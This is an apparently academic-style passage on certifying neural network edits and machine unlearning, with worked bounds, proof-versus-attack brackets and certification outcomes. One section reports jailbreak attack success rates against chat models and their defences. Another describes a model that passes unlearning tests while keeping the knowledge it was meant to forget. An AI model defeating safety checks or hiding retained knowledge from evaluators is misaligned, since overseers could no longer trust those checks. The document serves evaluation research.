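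Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, tighten a bound by tracking the direction of an error. They check whether a model that has had training records deleted is close enough to one retrained without those records. Their simpler bound limits the size of the difference between the two models' parameters and assumes the worst direction. Suppose the difference is at most 0.1 and a difference in the worst direction can change the outputs by 10 times its size. The outputs may then be off by as much as 1. The tighter bound first estimates the difference. If the estimated part moves the outputs by only 0.05 and the estimate is accurate to within 0.01, the outputs are off by at most 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.2, the tighter bound certifies the model, while the simpler one is inconclusive.

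If the verifier can't tighten the bound enough, it can split the problem into cases. When x is zero or below, the neuron outputs 0 and the margin is 0.5x − 0.1. When x is positive, the neuron outputs x and the margin is −0.5x − 0.1. Neither margin exceeds −0.1, so the claim holds for every x. The number of cases grows quickly, so Gokavarapu's design splits only after the relaxation is inconclusive.

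A spurious counterexample can help choose the split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) takes the input where the linear bound comes closest to a violation and uses it to find where the relaxation is too loose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also splits when a counterexample is spurious, but on relations between neurons instead of on individual neurons.

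A feasibility screen can split the set of edits in a similar way. Each smaller region gets its own linearisation, with a smaller remainder. If every region is infeasible after allowing for its remainder, no edit in the set works. Splitting is practical for an edit with two or three components, but with 1,024 components there are quickly too many regions to check.

The next step is to vary the cap on the edit's size. In the two-ordering example, the linear screen fails at a cap of 1 and passes at 1.12, so the cap was the obstacle. If the screen fails at every cap, the requirements conflict for this kind of edit, and making the edit larger won't help.

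In that case the engineer can enlarge the edit family, for example by changing weights as well as activations, or by editing several layers. On the threshold-gate transformer, ablation succeeded even though steering failed at every strength tested.

The last step is to search for a counterexample, since one is enough to refute the claim. If the verifier can't prove an edit safe, the engineer looks for a prompt on which the edit fails. If the claim is that no edit works, the engineer looks for one that does and runs it on the real model.

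Automatic verifiers often run a quick search before attempting a proof. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. It then tries a coarse approximation, a more precise one and finally, where possible, an exact analysis.

### Proved and attacked radii

When an engineer has both a proof and an attack, the true value lies between them:

proved radius ≤ true radius ≤ attacked radius

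For the softmax transformer of Uddin and colleagues, the bracket for removal runs from 0.0091, the largest noise the proof covers, to 0.03, where the attack succeeds. The proof therefore shows that the edit withstands noise of 0.005, and the attack shows that it does not withstand 0.05. Whether it withstands 0.02 is undecided.

The width of the bracket shows how much remains unknown. The attacked radius is 3.3 times the proved one for removal, and 6.3 and 10.2 times for the two preservation claims. Uddin and colleagues interpret this gap as a measure of how loose the proof is, not how fragile the edit is. The gap can also be wide because the attack is weak. The bracket alone can't distinguish a loose proof from a weak attack, but an exact solver can, on networks small enough for it. A narrow bracket at a small radius would be evidence of fragility.

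A bracket can also reveal bugs. If the proved radius is larger than the radius at which an attack succeeded, either the verifier or the attack must be wrong.

Recording a solver's timeout as a failure can produce a false upper limit on the true radius. Suppose a solver proves a claim at a radius of 0.1 and times out at 0.2. The proof at 0.1 is still valid, but the true radius could be above 0.2, for example 0.5. The code that Uddin and colleagues used records timeouts as failures, but no query timed out in the searches for the radii they report.

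The same kind of bracket applies to the size of the edit needed. The largest size cap at which a proof rules out every edit is a lower limit, and the smallest edit that works on the real model is an upper limit.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

An attack can miss counterexamples. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the share of 50 harmful requests that three chat models still refused under attack. This share is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed on more requests.

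With no defence, all three models refused 0% of the requests. Four deterministic defences left that rate at 0% in every case but one, where it was 2%. With three defences that randomly alter the input, the models still refused between 62% and 88% of the requests.

Chen and colleagues call those higher figures loose. They expect the true robustness to be low even with randomisation, because the attacker could add enough text to change what a request appeared to mean. They think the randomness makes counterexamples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

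The outcome also depends on how well the attacker sets up the search, so a weak search can make a system look much more robust than it is. In a separate test of one model with one deterministic defence, a search that didn't account for the defence succeeded on 8% of requests. A search of the same length that did account for it succeeded on 88%, and a longer one on 99.3%.

Chen and colleagues therefore also prove lower bounds for safety detectors that average their decision over random changes to the input. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same under an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For one based on Llama-3-8B, the average is 6.41, but only for changes within a fixed stretch of added text. The proofs cover far smaller changes than the 20 tokens added in the attacks. The proofs and attacks also use different set-ups, so their results aren't lower and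 upper bounds on the same quantity.

A failed search for a prompt that breaks an edit should also be reported with the method and the amount of computation used, because it does not prove that no such prompt exists. Similarly, a verifier that treated a failed attack as a proof would give wrong answers on the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

### Rejecting an edit without showing that it is unsafe

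Withholding an uncertified edit can be the right decision even when the edit is probably safe. Suppose 80 of every 100 proposed edits are safe, and a sound check certifies half of the safe ones. Then 40 edits pass and 60 fail, and of those 60, 40 are safe and 20 are unsafe. A failed edit is therefore twice as likely to be safe as unsafe, but withholding it still makes sense if releasing an unsafe edit would do more than twice as much harm as withholding a safe one.

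The looser the check, the less we learn about an edit from its failure. If the check certifies only 5% of the safe edits, 96 edits fail and 76 of them (79%) are safe, almost the same share as the 80% before the check. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) considers an extreme case: whether a worst-case bound could prove that compressing a model leaves its accept-or-reject decisions unchanged. Such a bound multiplies together the largest possible amplification in each transformer block, and the paper concludes that it would be far too loose to be informative. Almost every model would fail this check, whether or not its decisions had changed.

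Zhao and colleagues separate the technical result from the release decision. Their verifier returns either "certified" or "inconclusive", and an inconclusive model may still meet the standard. A separate release rule then withholds, repairs or recomputes the model, and any repaired model has to pass the check again. They count a false release only when the verifier certifies a model that doesn't meet the standard. Withholding a model that does meet the standard also has a downside, so an engineer should count those cases too where the truth is known.

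Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, report failures in more detail. They edit the written instructions that a language model follows when it grades students' answers, and they check each edit on fresh answers. To be certified, an edit has to correct at least 80% of the grading errors it targets and spoil at most 8% of the decisions that were already right. Confidence bounds, and not just the observed rates, have to meet these limits. The check has three outcomes:

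- An edit is "certified" if all the bounds meet their limits.
- It is "rejected" if there was enough data but at least one bound missed its limit.
- It is "unsupported" if the sample was too small for even a perfect result to meet the limits, or if the edit targets a kind of error that the check doesn't cover.

The required sample size follows from the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of right decisions that an edit spoils. If the edit spoils none of n right decisions, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. If an edit must meet four limits with a combined error of 5%, split equally, α is 0.0125 for each. Bringing the bound down to 8% then requires at least 53 decisions that were right before the edit, with none spoiled. The check also requires at least 20 targeted errors, all of which the edit must correct. With only 40 right decisions, the bound is 10.4%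 even if none are spoiled, so the edit is unsupported.

A rejection also doesn't show that an edit's true rate of spoiled decisions is above the 8% limit. If an edit spoils 4 of 100 right decisions, the observed rate is only 4%, but the upper bound is about 10.9%, so the check rejects the edit. To show that the true rate is above 8%, the engineer would need a lower confidence bound above 8%.

Pu and colleagues keep the old instructions whether an edit is unsupported or rejected, so the label doesn't affect which version is in use, but it does help in choosing the next step. An unsupported edit needs more data or a wider check, while a rejected one may need to be changed. For an edit to a language model, "refuted by a counterexample", "bound too loose" and "out of time" would be equally useful labels.

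### A screen that its own reference fails

If every candidate fails a screen, the screen may be at fault. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found this by testing the screen on models that should pass. They taught nine small language models eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They then used several unlearning methods to produce 820 candidates across 45 combinations of model and random seed. For each combination, they also trained a reference model on the same data without the four facts to forget. A perfectly unlearned model should resemble this reference.

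Their original standard had three parts. A statistical test looked for leftover knowledge of the forgotten facts. The loss on the facts to keep could be at most 0.5 nats, where a loss of 0 means the model predicts the text with certainty. Finally, after the candidate relearned the forgotten facts, it could differ from the model before unlearning by at most 0.5 nats, a limit meant to detect lasting damage.

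Only 3 of the 820 candidates met the standard, but this is weak evidence that the unlearning methods were poor, because the reference model met it in only 1 of the 45 combinations. The model before unlearning had learned the facts to keep and lost none of them, yet it failed the limit on those facts in 41 combinations. Its median loss on them was 1.20 nats, so the limit required better recall than the model had before unlearning.

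The relearning limit had a similar fault. Yang and Yeung gave the same extra training to the model as it was before unlearning, and in 31 combinations the result differed by more than 0.5 nats from the model without that training. Most of this difference came from the extra training, and it generally grew with the number of training steps.

Yang and Yeung then set new limits relative to the reference, with a tolerance based on how much repeated retraining runs differ. Under these limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen models, which had the widest tolerance because their retraining runs varied most. When every model had to meet the narrowest tolerance, only four candidates passed. The number of certified candidates thus depends heavily on the tolerance, which they estimated from just three retraining runs per model family.

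A shortage of data had the opposite effect on their test for leftover knowledge, which passed every candidate. The test ranks a candidate's loss on m forgotten facts against its loss on n facts that no model has seen, after subtracting the original model's loss on each. The strongest possible sign of leftover knowledge is that every forgotten fact ranks as more familiar than every unseen one. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, that is 1/70, or 0.014. Because the test covered up to 20 candidates at once, excluding even one required a probability of 0.0025 or less.

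With four unseen facts, the test therefore couldn't exclude any of the 820 candidates, however much they remembered. With 16, the smallest possible value falls to 1/4,845, and the test excluded 498. Too little data let every candidate pass because candidates counted as having forgotten until the data showed otherwise, whereas in the check that Pu and colleagues use, too little data blocks every edit. Of the 322 candidates that passed the 16-fact test, only 28% were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it.

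A screen can also be impossible to pass even with plenty of data. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, the test excluded all 16 candidates in each of three runs. A model can partly infer the answers to be forgotten from the data it keeps, so even retraining doesn't remove enough knowledge of them to pass the test. The retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on those answers, compared with about 8 on questions about facts it had never seen.

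Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this result. Two situations can look identical to an evaluator who has no reference model, even though the retained data reveal the forgotten fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two, but any fixed rule must choose the same candidate in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Under their assumptions, an evaluator without the reference model can choose reliably only if they can work out the right amount from what is observable. Their selection method therefore reports "uncertified" when it can't identify that amount, when the test has too little data, or when no candidate meets the limits.

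Passing a screen can also be misleading. Yang and Yeung took the model before unlearning and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers it was supposed to forget. This left the knowledge intact, but in 12 of the 45 combinations the altered model passed every test that only runs the model. A test that retrains the model should detect this, since the model would recover the answers almost immediately.

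From such cases they argue that no finite set of queries can certify unlearning, but only for evaluators who have no reference model, see only the model's outputs and must allow for any possible candidate. They leave open whether certification is possible with access to the weights, a known training process or a restricted set of methods. They also leave open whether tests that choose each query based on earlier answers could certify unlearning, which Uddin and colleagues show is impossible for deterministic tests.
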